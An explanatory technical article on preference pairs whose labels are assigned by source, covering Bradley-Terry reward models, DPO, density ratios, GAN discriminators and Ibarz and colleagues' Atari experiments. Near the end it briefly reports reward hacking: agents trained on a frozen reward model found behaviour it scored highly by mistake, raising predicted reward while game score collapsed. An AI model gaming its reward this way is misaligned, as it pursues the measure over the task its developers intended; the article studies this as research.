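# Preference labels made by assuming one data source beats another

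## Preference pairs, reward models and labels assigned by source

A preference pair is a training example made of two pieces of behaviour from the same situation, such as two answers to one question, and a label that marks one as better. Developers use large sets of these pairs to train language models and agents that play video games or control simulated robots. They call the better item *chosen* and the other *rejected*. Training pushes the model towards behaviour like the chosen items and away from behaviour like the rejected ones.

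To label a preference pair, a person or a second language model usually compares the two items and picks one. A developer can instead assign the label by source. If an expert produced one item and a beginner the other, the developer marks the expert's as chosen without looking at either. Developers can do the same with a human's text and a model's, or with answers from a large model and a small one. These labels cost almost nothing, but their accuracy depends on how often the favored source produces the better item.

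### Why developers collect comparisons

The simplest way to teach a language model good behaviour is imitation. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers take a model already trained on a very large body of text and train it further on prompts paired with good responses, raising the probability that the model assigns to those responses. Comparisons are easier to supply than good responses. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says a core reason for the success of these methods is that people and models both find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar point about games: an annotator only has to judge the outcome, while a demonstrator must know how to play. The paper adds that an agent which purely imitates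 a human cannot get much better than that human.

As Lambert notes, the "chosen" answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure that became standard, which OpenAI used to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. A team of 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on a set of about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked model outputs for about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that gives any response a score. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to make the language model produce high-scoring responses. In this step the language model is the *policy*, the general term for the rule an agent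 uses to choose its actions. A language model's actions are the pieces of text it writes.

### From comparisons to scores

A label records which of two items won, and a reward model has to output a number. The bridge between them is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 that treats each comparison as a noisy contest between two hidden scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

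Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses to it, $\succ$ means "preferred to", and $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to every score for a prompt doesn't change it.

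To fit a reward model, developers look for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the loss, the quantity that training reduces, as

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, $y_w$ is the chosen response (the winner), $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser), $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the set, and $\phi$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the network. A pair that the network already orders as labelled, with a margin of three points, adds about 0.05 to the loss. The same margin in the wrong direction adds about 3.05, so confident disagreements with the labels dominate the training. For a game-playing agent the formula is the same, except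 that the items are short clips of play and the score of a clip is the sum of the rewards that the network predicts over its length.

With the reward model in hand, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

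The policy $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, gives each response $y$ a probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model after SFT. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, and $\beta > 0$ sets how heavily that divergence is penalized. Without such a penalty, the policy can drift into kinds of text on which the reward model is no longer accurate.

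### Training on pairs without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can do without the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the objective just given. For any reward function $r$, mathematicians already knew the best policy $\pi^*$ in closed form: it takes the reference policy and multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that relation for the reward gives

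$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses and very costly to estimate. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the policy and its reference copy:

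$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is again the average over the preference pairs, and $s_\theta$ is the score that the policy implies for a response:

$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The language model thus acts as its own reward model. The implied score of a response is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's current probability and its probability when training began. Each training step makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the most weight on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

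DPO remains in wide use. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) give three reasons in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*: it takes less computation than methods that sample fresh responses during training, it works in domains where no program can check the answer, and it provides a better starting point than SFT alone for later reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

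Both losses assume that $y_w$ beat $y_l$ and have no term for how the label was made. The calculation is the same whether an expert spent ten minutes comparing the two responses or the label was assigned without any comparison.

### Labels assigned by source

The first replacement for human annotators was the *judge*, a language model that developers ask to compare or score responses. Lambert dates the use of judges to GPT-4, since earlier models were too unreliable. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical pipeline, used for the openly documented model family Tülu 3. The developers started from 271,000 prompts, collected responses from a pool of strong models and had OpenAI's GPT-4o score them. The highest-scoring response to a prompt became the chosen one and a lower-scoring response the rejected one. But Curci and colleagues list studies in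 which superficial features such as length and formatting swayed judges, as did a resemblance between the judge and the model that wrote the response.

A source label does away with the judge as well. The *source* is whatever produced an item: a person, a model, a saved copy of a model from some point in its training (a checkpoint), or a model under a particular prompt. The developer adopts an *assumed ordering*, a rule that everything from source A counts as better than everything from source B, and labels every pair by that rule. Three orderings account for most of the practice:

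- The expert over the early policy. Ibarz and colleagues paired clips of a human playing an Atari game with clips of a barely trained agent and marked the human's clip as chosen.
- Human-written text over model-written text. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, took the answer in a fine-tuning dataset, which they treat as human, as chosen and the model's own answer to the same prompt as rejected.
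- The larger model over the smaller. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, ranked answers from language models with 30, 13 and 7 billion parameters in that order, and also ranked better-prompted models above worse-prompted ones.

The size ordering has also been used outside experiments. Geng and Lambert (2026) report in *Research in the Wild* that the developers of Olmo 3, an open model from late 2025, used it to build part of their preference data.

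The most obvious reason to assign labels by source is cost. Geng and colleagues estimate that scoring the Tülu 3 data with GPT-4o cost roughly 10,000 US dollars, or just under four cents a prompt. They replaced the scoring with a rule that always prefers the larger model's answer. The saving over human labels is far greater. In *Lecture 7*, a set of course slides, Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs between one and more than ten dollars, which for 271,000 prompts would total between about 270,000 and more than 2.7 million dollars. According to Lambert, a small contract with a data vendor costs about half a million dollars, with deliveries over about six weeks. Human comparisons also provide information slowly, at only a few hundred bits per annotator per hour by Ibarz and colleagues' estimate.

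Assuming an ordering saves only a modest amount of money compared with using an AI judge, and the saving shrinks as models get cheaper. One AI judgment already costs less than a cent, according to the slides. Still, 10,000 dollars may determine whether a university group can run an experiment. Another reason to assume an ordering, which falling prices don't affect, is that it requires no judge. A useful judge generally has to be at least as capable as the models it assesses, and developers working at the limit of current ability, or those who want to avoid depending on a proprietary model, may not have one. Both responses in each pair still have to be generated, so that cost remains.

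### Better on average and better in this pair

The statement that source A beats source B can mean two things. Let $u(x,y)$ be the true quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $y_A$ and $y_B$ be responses from the two sources. The statement can mean that A's responses are better on average over many prompts, $\mathbb{E}[u(x,y_A)] > \mathbb{E}[u(x,y_B)]$, or that a particular response from A is better than a particular response from B to the same prompt, $u(x,y_A) > u(x,y_B)$. Labeling by source assumes the second claim for every pair, but the evidence for the ordering, such as benchmark scores, nearly always concerns the average.

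Suppose model A answers 60% of questions correctly and model B 50%, with independent errors. Only A is right on 30% of the questions, only B is right on 20%, and both are right or both wrong on the other 50%. A rule that always prefers A labels 30% of the pairs correctly and 20% backwards, and it picks a winner in the remaining 50% even though neither answer is more correct. The rule can't record a tie, as a human annotator can, or mark a pair as not comparable. Annotators in the Atari experiments could do both, and the researchers discarded the pairs marked as not comparable.

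In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built training data from seven pairs of models, each pair from one family, and always marked the larger model's response as chosen. They checked the final answers against known correct ones. The larger model did better on average in all seven pairs, by 6 to 8 percentage points on reasoning questions and by 14 to 16 on tasks that required searching for information. But in only about a fifth of the response pairs did one answer match the known correct one while the other didn't. In those pairs, the larger model had the correct answer 84.5% to 89.1% of the time on the search tasks and only about 66% of the time on the reasoning questions.

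These figures are consistent with each other. If exactly one answer is correct in 20% of the pairs, and the label prefers the correct answer in two thirds of those, the larger model's lead is 20 × (2/3 − 1/3), or about 7 points. So a model can lead consistently on a benchmark even when a third of the checkable labels are backwards. Sun and colleagues could not tell whether the labels were right for the other 80% of the pairs. Two wrong answers may still differ in the quality of their reasoning, which their check did not measure.

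Other estimates depend on the models and the judge. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o judge pairs of responses from a 3-billion-parameter and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and it agreed with the label favoring the larger model 80.5% of the time. GPT-4o can be wrong, so this figure is only a rough estimate of the labels' accuracy. Kim and colleagues concede that their assumptions are "often wrong" for individual responses because generation involves chance, and they filtered their pairs before training.

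The source assumed to be better can also be worse on average. InstructGPT's contractors preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no training on human feedback. A rule based on size alone would have labelled most of those pairs backwards. For this reason, Curci and colleagues pair only models from the same family, where size reliably predicts benchmark performance.

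## What a model learns when the label only records the source

Suppose every preference pair contains one response from source A and one from source B, and A's response is always labeled better. A reward model can then reduce its loss only by detecting which response came from A. The score that best fits these labels has an exact form that does not include response quality.

### The best-fitting score

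Let $p_A(y\mid x)$ be the probability that source A produces response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $p_B(y\mid x)$ the same for source B. Take two different responses to one prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$, in random order. The pair can have arisen in two ways. Either A wrote $y_1$ and B wrote $y_2$, or A wrote $y_2$ and B wrote $y_1$. The label favors $y_1$ only in the first case, so (leaving out the prompt to keep the formula short)

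$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{p_A(y_1)\,p_B(y_2)}{p_A(y_1)\,p_B(y_2) + p_A(y_2)\,p_B(y_1)}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $p_B(y_1)\,p_B(y_2)$ turns this into the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\left(\log\frac{p_A(y_1)}{p_B(y_1)} - \log\frac{p_A(y_2)}{p_B(y_2)}\right)$$

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, use this derivation in a proof about DPO. The reward-model loss is lowest when the predicted probability for each pair matches how often the label actually goes that way. The best-fitting reward is therefore

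$$r(x,y) = \log p_A(y\mid x) - \log p_B(y\mid x) + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ can be any amount that depends on the prompt alone. The fraction $p_A/p_B$ is the *density ratio*, which measures how much likelier A is than B to produce the response. If A writes $y_1$ three times as often as B does, and B writes $y_2$ twice as often as A does, the scores are $\log 3 = 1.10$ and $-\log 2 = -0.69$. The label favors $y_1$ in six cases out of seven.

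The same loss leads to a different reward when a human annotator picks the winner. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) shows that if the annotator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the best reward is the logarithm of the annotator's preference distribution. The sources then determine only which pairs the annotator sees, whereas under a source label they also determine the winner.

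### A detector of source A

Machine-learning researchers already knew this result from generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. One network, the generator, produces items such as images. A second, the discriminator, estimates the probability that an item is a real training example and not the generator's work. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

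$$D^*(y) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(y)}{p_{\text{data}}(y) + p_g(y)}$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$ are the distributions of real and generated items. The log-odds of this probability, $\log\frac{D^*}{1-D^*}$, equal $\log p_{\text{data}} - \log p_g$. That is the reward derived above, with the real data as source A and the generator as source B.

The original discriminator scores one item at a time. *The relativistic discriminator* (2018) proposes a version that compares a real item with a fake one, using the loss $-\log\sigma(C(\text{real}) - C(\text{fake}))$, where $C$ is the network's raw score. This loss is the same as the reward-model loss on source labels.

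Some researchers use the equivalence on purpose, as in adversarial imitation methods for reinforcement learning. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small "student" models to imitate a "teacher" model, GPT-5-Chat, with access to its text but not its internal probabilities. They fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model, which they call a discriminator, to score the teacher's responses above the student's.

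### Why a wrong answer can outrank a correct one

The density ratio reflects every difference between the two sources, including habits that don't improve a response. Suppose A answers correctly 80% of the time and uses bold text 75% of the time, while B answers correctly 50% of the time and uses bold 20% of the time. The two traits are independent within each source.

| Response | Share of A's responses | Share of B's responses | Density ratio | Score |
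|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, bold | 60% | 10% | 6 | 1.79 |
| Wrong, bold | 15% | 10% | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| Correct, plain | 20% | 40% | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Wrong, plain | 5% | 40% | 0.125 | −2.08 |

A wrong answer in bold scores 1.10 points more than a correct answer in plain text. The traits are independent, so their contributions add up. Being correct adds $\log 4 = 1.39$ points, and being bold adds $\log 12 = 2.48$. Several small stylistic traits could together outweigh correctness, even if none did so alone.

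The label favors the correct answer in 40% of pairs and the wrong one in 10%. In the other 50%, both answers are correct or both are wrong. When only one answer is correct, the label is therefore right four times out of five. That makes the assumed ordering look reasonable as a measure of correctness, but the label's errors are concentrated in one kind of pair.

| Pair in which one answer is correct | Share of all pairs | How often the label favors the correct answer |
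|---|---|---|
| Correct bold against wrong plain | 24.5% | 98% |
| Both bold | 7.5% | 80% |
| Both plain | 10% | 80% |
| Correct plain against wrong bold | 8% | 25% |

When a pair contains a wrong bold answer and a correct plain one, the bold answer comes from source A in three cases out of four, so the reward model learns to prefer it.

Curci and colleagues give a formula for how well a single feature predicts a source label. If the feature appears in a fraction $p_f(A)$ of A's responses and $p_f(B)$ of B's, a classifier that sees only this feature picks the chosen response with accuracy

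$$\text{Acc}_f = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\big|\,p_f(A) - p_f(B)\,\big|$$

In the example, bold text alone identifies the chosen response 77.5% of the time, and correctness alone only 65% of the time.

### Random errors and errors that depend on the source

A 20% error rate alone does not cause this outcome. An annotator who knows which answers are correct might toss a coin when two answers are equally correct, and otherwise pick the wrong one at random 20% of the time. A correct answer would then beat a wrong one in 80% of comparisons, whatever the formatting. The best-fitting reward would still put correct answers 1.39 points ahead of wrong ones, but it would add nothing for bold text. The source rule makes just as many errors as this annotator, but its errors depend on formatting.

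More generally, let $P$ be the probability that the label favors $y_1$ before any errors, and suppose each label flips with probability $\varepsilon$, regardless of the content. The new probability is

$$P_\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon(1-P), \qquad\text{so}\qquad P_\varepsilon - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(P - \tfrac12\right)$$

If fewer than half the labels flip, the factor $1-2\varepsilon$ is positive, so the favorite in each pair stays the same and only the size of the preference shrinks. With 20% of labels flipped, a difference of three points looks like 1.22 points, and a difference of one point looks like 0.57.

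Three steps of 0.57 add up to 1.71, not 1.22, so in general no set of scores fits randomly flipped labels exactly. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when the Bradley-Terry model cannot reproduce the preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward depends on which pairs the developers sampled. Random flips preserve the direction of each pairwise preference, but the fitted scores may not agree with all of them.

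The log density ratio between the two sources always fits source labels exactly, so a good fit is no evidence that the assumed ordering is correct. If a reward model predicts source labels accurately on new pairs, that shows only that the two sources are easy to tell apart.

The condition that fewer than half the labels are wrong has to hold within each kind of pair. In the example, the source rule mislabels 20% of all the pairs where one answer is correct and the other is wrong. But it mislabels 75% of the pairs where the correct answer is plain and the wrong one is bold, so the model learns to prefer the wrong answer in those pairs.

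When label errors are random, more data gives a more precise estimate of the true preference. With source labels, more data only gives a more precise estimate of the density ratio, including the part that comes from features like bold text. Curci and colleagues point out that for a fixed pair of models, the difference in a feature's frequency does not average out as the dataset grows. The difference can also be hidden, because if model A uses a marker more often than B in mathematics and less often in programming, the two gaps may cancel over the whole dataset. The marker still predicts the label within each subject, and the model in training can recognize the subject from the prompt.

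### What DPO aims at

The same calculation gives the target of DPO. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, express the policy $\pi^*$ that minimizes the DPO loss through the odds of the label:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)} \left(\frac{P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)}{P(y_2\succ y_1\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

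Under source labels, those odds equal the density ratio of $y_1$ divided by the density ratio of $y_2$. Substituting them gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_A(y\mid x)}{p_B(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Reinforcement learning on the source-trained reward has the same optimum when it includes the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Where that optimum lies relative to A depends on the reference policy and $\beta$.

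Suppose first that the model in training is itself source B, so that $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} = p_B$. With $\beta = 1$ the two copies of $p_B$ cancel and the target is exactly $p_A$. In this case the source detector is the ideal reward for imitation, a fact on which *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) builds a training method for image generators. Chen and colleagues prove the same formula for their self-play method, with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ puts the target somewhere between B and A, and a smaller one puts it beyond A. For the bold-text example the targets are:

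| $\beta$ | Correct | Bold |
|---|---|---|
| (source B, the start) | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 67% | 46% |
| 1 (source A) | 80% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 97% |

Developers often set $\beta$ near 0.1, so the formal target can lie far beyond A. In this example the overshoot is mostly desirable. The policy can write correct answers that also use bold text, so the high score for bold text doesn't reduce correctness. The outcome is worse if the two traits compete or if A's habit is a fault. If A shows a fault somewhat more often than B, the policy ends up showing it nearly always.

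If the reference policy is source A, the target is $p_A\,(p_A/p_B)^{1/\beta}$. For every $\beta$, this target lies beyond A in the direction that leads from B to A. Won and colleagues note that developers commonly fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO, which brings it close to A. They tested this case in a simulation with a small set of possible outputs. They chose a target $\pi^*$ and a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, calculated the source B needed to reach that target, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi^*)^{\beta}$, and labelled every sample from the reference policy as better than every sample from B. DPO converged to the intended target, and the other preference losses they tried came less close. As they acknowledge, a developer would already have to know the target policy to sample from this B.

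The reference policy can also be a third model. DPO then applies the difference between A and B to that model, even if it is already better than both.

### Where training falls short of the optimum

The formulas assume a network of unlimited capacity, trained to minimum loss on unlimited data, and real training can end up far from what they predict. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, ran DPO on a 3-billion-parameter model with GPT-5.1's answers as chosen and saved answers from the policy as rejected. The formula predicts a move towards GPT-5.1 for every $\beta$, but a judge preferred the trained model to the original in only 46.9% of comparisons, excluding ties. SFT on the same GPT-5.1 answers reached 79.0%, so the answers were worth learning from. DPO applied after SFT reached 82.0%.

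Finite data is one reason for such gaps. Long responses almost never recur, so the training set doesn't contain the same comparison labelled both ways. The network can learn the six-in-seven probability in the earlier example only if it treats similar responses alike. A network flexible enough to memorize the pairs can keep reducing its loss by scoring every A response further above every B response. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that training a discriminator to completion on a finite dataset would overfit for this reason.

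A limited network can use only the features it detects. Suppose the reward model in the example detects bold text but can't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Bold answers then score $\log(0.75/0.20) = 1.32$ and plain ones $\log(0.25/0.80) = -1.16$. A policy that starts as source B and trains on this reward with $\beta = 0.5$ has a target of 97% bold text, while its accuracy stays at 50%. The full density ratio avoided this harm in the example, but here the network has learned only the shortcut. Chi and colleagues' experiments also suggest that real networks don't reach the optimum. Replacing their pairwise loss with an ordinary classification loss should make no difference at the optimum, apart from $c(x)$, but it lowered a student's score from 48.9 to 47.9.

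Telling two sources apart is also a different task from ranking one model's answers. Many reinforcement-learning methods sample several answers from the policy to the same prompt and reward the better ones, so they need a reward model that scores those answers differently. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) shows that a Bradley-Terry reward model can separate a teacher's answers from a student's while giving all the student's answers nearly the same score.

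Wiliński and colleagues measured both abilities with a discriminator that used eight features, including length and a judge's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. Given a random answer from GPT-5.1 and one from GPT-OSS-20B, it would rank GPT-5.1's higher 83% of the time for answers written for adults and 91% for answers written for children. They then had it pick the best of 16 answers by GPT-OSS-20B. Its pick beat a random one of the 16 in 58.2% of comparisons, excluding ties. The 16 answers were often similar, which probably explains part of the drop.

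The labels contain no information about responses that neither source writes. Goodfellow and colleagues' proof leaves the discriminator undefined for these responses, and in practice the network extrapolates a score. Reinforcement learning can push the policy toward such responses. This happened when Chi and colleagues froze their discriminator and trained a student against it. After about 300 steps, the student was writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word), quite unlike the teacher's. When they kept updating the discriminator on the student's latest responses, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. The student's new habits then appeared among the rejected responses, so the discriminator could learn to score them low.

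### When the density ratio tracks quality

The density ratio ranks responses by quality if A and B differ only in how often they reach each level of quality. In symbols, with $u(x,y)$ as the true quality,

$$p_A(y\mid x) = p_B(y\mid x)\; g\big(x, u(x,y)\big)$$

for some function $g$ that increases with $u$. This holds if A is simply B with a filter, for example if a developer samples several responses from B and keeps the truly best one. It also holds if A is the optimal result of training B on the true quality with the usual penalty. In that case $p_A \propto p_B\,e^{u/\beta}$, and the log density ratio equals $u/\beta$ plus a constant, so the source labels recover the true reward up to scale.

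Won and colleagues interpret the condition by treating the change from B to A as an update on evidence that a response has some property. If that property is correctness, the density ratio is proportional to the probability that the response is correct. But they prove that a suitable property exists for any two models that give every response nonzero probability. In the bold-text example, that property is a mixture of being correct and being bold. The developer still has to show that the property separating the two sources is the one that matters.

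The condition doesn't have to hold exactly, as long as quality contributes more to the ratio than everything else does. If B used bold text 60% of the time instead of 20%, bold would add only $\log 2 = 0.69$ points, compared with 1.39 for correctness, so the correct plain answer would outrank the wrong bold one. It therefore helps to use two sources with similar styles and a large difference in quality. Choosing two models from one family is an attempt to do this, but Curci and colleagues measured large differences in length and formatting even within families.

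Developers can also weaken the link between source and label by adding comparisons within one source. *CoRe* (2026), a paper on video generation, warns that a discriminator trained only on real and generated videos learns "realness" and may rely on artifacts that viewers don't notice. Its remedy is to add pairs in which both videos are real but one has a known flaw, such as static or unstable motion. The reward model can't rank these pairs by realness, so it has to learn something about quality. But someone must first identify the flawed videos, which requires the kind of quality judgment that source labels were meant to avoid.

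## Expert demonstrations over the early policy in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the source assumed to be better is usually a set of expert demonstrations, and the other is the policy being trained. The demonstrations stay the same while the policy improves, so the assumption can be correct at the start of training and wrong by the end.

Ibarz and colleagues applied the ordering only at the start. They trained agents on nine Atari games with the score covered by a black background. The agents learned instead from recordings of an expert game tester and comparisons between short clips of play.

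### Automatic labels in nine Atari games

Training had five steps:

1. The agent learned to imitate the recordings.
2. The researchers let the agent play and drew random pairs of clips from its play. Each clip lasted 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds.
3. An annotator compared the clips in each pair, and the researchers trained the reward model on the labels.
4. The agent trained on the recordings again, this time with rewards from the reward model.
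5. In each of 500 rounds, the agent played 100,000 steps for the predicted reward, the annotator compared clips from the latest play, and the reward model trained on all the labels so far.

The researchers added the source labels at step 3. They paired every clip from the agent's initial play with a random clip from the recordings and marked the recorded clip as preferred. Each comparison by the annotator involved two clips, so $k$ comparisons came with $2k$ automatic labels. The largest of four labelling schedules had 6,800 comparisons, 500 of them at the start, so it gained 1,000 automatic labels. These made up two thirds of the reward model's first training data but about 13% by the end. The smaller schedules, with 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 comparisons, kept the same proportions.

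In most runs the annotator was a program that preferred the clip with the higher game score. The researchers also hired human annotators but never combined their comparisons with automatic labels.

Unlike two answers to the same prompt, two random clips may show quite different moments of a game, so the expert's clip can be uneventful while the agent's contains a lucky hit. The training loss gave some protection against the resulting wrong labels. To allow for careless annotators, the researchers assumed that 10% of labels were random and replaced the predicted probability $P$ with $0.9P + 0.05$. A wrong label can then add at most $-\log 0.05$, or about 3, to the loss, however confident the reward model is.

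The table compares the expert's average score with the average score of agents trained on the largest schedule plus automatic labels. The last column shows the effect of adding those labels to agents that already had the recordings and the comparisons.

| Game | Expert | Agent | Effect of automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | Helped |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | Helped |
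| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | Helped |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | No significant difference |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | No significant difference |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | No significant difference |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | No significant difference |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | No significant difference |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | Hurt |

The three games in which the labels helped are hard to explore. In Private Eye, an agent trained with comparisons but no automatic labels did worse than one trained by imitation alone. Points are rare in Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, so most clips contain none, and the annotator program marks pairs of such clips as ties. An automatic label always marks the expert's clip as better, which trains the reward model to score the places the expert visits above those where the agent wanders. This is probably why the labels helped. They saved little labour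 by comparison. At the researchers' rate of 750 comparisons an hour, an annotator would take 80 minutes to produce 1,000 labels.

Ibarz and colleagues also tried having the annotator compare two expert clips with each other. They hoped this would teach the reward model about more of the game, but it didn't change the agents' performance.

### The demonstrator's skill as a limit

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and the best strategy is to open a tunnel so the ball bounces around behind the wall. The expert never did this, and Ibarz and colleagues blame the low quality of the recordings for the harm in this game. The individual labels may have been mostly correct, because the early agent was an imitation of the same expert. But a reward model trained on them learns to favor what distinguishes the expert's play, which doesn't include tunnelling.

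The Breakout result is weak evidence, however, because each experiment had only three runs and scores depended heavily on whether an agent happened to discover the tunnel. In Pong and Enduro, the agents also overtook the expert, but the automatic labels did no significant harm, possibly because thousands of comparisons based on the real score outweighed them.

The recordings hurt scores in another way in Enduro. Agents that never saw them averaged 1,600 points on the largest schedule, against 1,200 for agents that had both the recordings and the automatic labels. The agents with recordings had to keep imitating the expert throughout training. Gradually removing that requirement raised scores in Enduro but lowered them in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agents still had much to learn from the expert.

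### Why the policy has to be early

Automatic labels describe the agent as it was before the first round of play. Ibarz and colleagues tested how much a reward model depends on newer data by freezing reward models from successful runs and using them to train new agents from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game, although they had a fully trained reward model from the beginning. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where they found behaviour that the reward model scored highly by mistake, and their predicted reward rose while their game score collapsed. During normal training, the annotator would have seen clips of that behaviour and rated them lower.

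A developer could try to get the same protection without human labelling by marking the agent's newest clips as worse than the expert's in every round. That exposes the reward model to new behaviour, but the labels become less accurate as the agent improves. For example, if an expert succeeds at a task in 95% of attempts and the developer always marks the expert's attempt as better, the label is wrong whenever the expert fails and the agent succeeds, which happens more often as the agent improves.

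| Policy's success rate | Only the expert succeeds | Only the policy succeeds | Both succeed or both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.5% | 0.5% | 14% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 2.5% | 50% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 4.5% | 86% |
| 95% | 4.75% | 4.75% | 90.5% |

At a success rate of 10%, hardly any labels are backwards, and most separate a success from a failure. At 90%, nearly a third of the labels are backwards among pairs with different outcomes. The larger change, shown in the last column, is that both attempts now succeed in most pairs. In those pairs, a reward model can predict the label only from details unrelated to success.

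### Adversarial imitation

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) applies the ordering for the whole of training. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, adapted the generator and discriminator of generative adversarial networks to agents that act. The policy takes the place of the generator. The discriminator $D(s,a)$ estimates the probability that a situation $s$ and the action $a$ taken in it come from the expert. With $\pi$ as the policy and $\pi_E$ as the expert, the objective is

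$$\min_\pi \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[\log D(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log(1-D(s,a))\big] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

(Ho and Ermon swap $D$ and $1-D$.) The last term rewards varied actions, and they set its weight $\lambda$ to zero in all but one of their tasks. The algorithm repeatedly records the current policy's behaviour, updates the discriminator to distinguish it from the expert's, and updates the policy to produce behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. Each round labels the policy's latest behaviour as inferior, however good it has become.

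For the best possible discriminator, the first two terms of the objective equal the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the policy's behaviour and the expert's, up to a constant. The divergence is zero only if the policy reaches each situation and takes each action there as often as the expert does. The objective therefore rewards the policy for matching the expert, but not for outperforming it. Ibarz and colleagues' agents could outperform the expert in Pong because they also had comparisons based on the real score.

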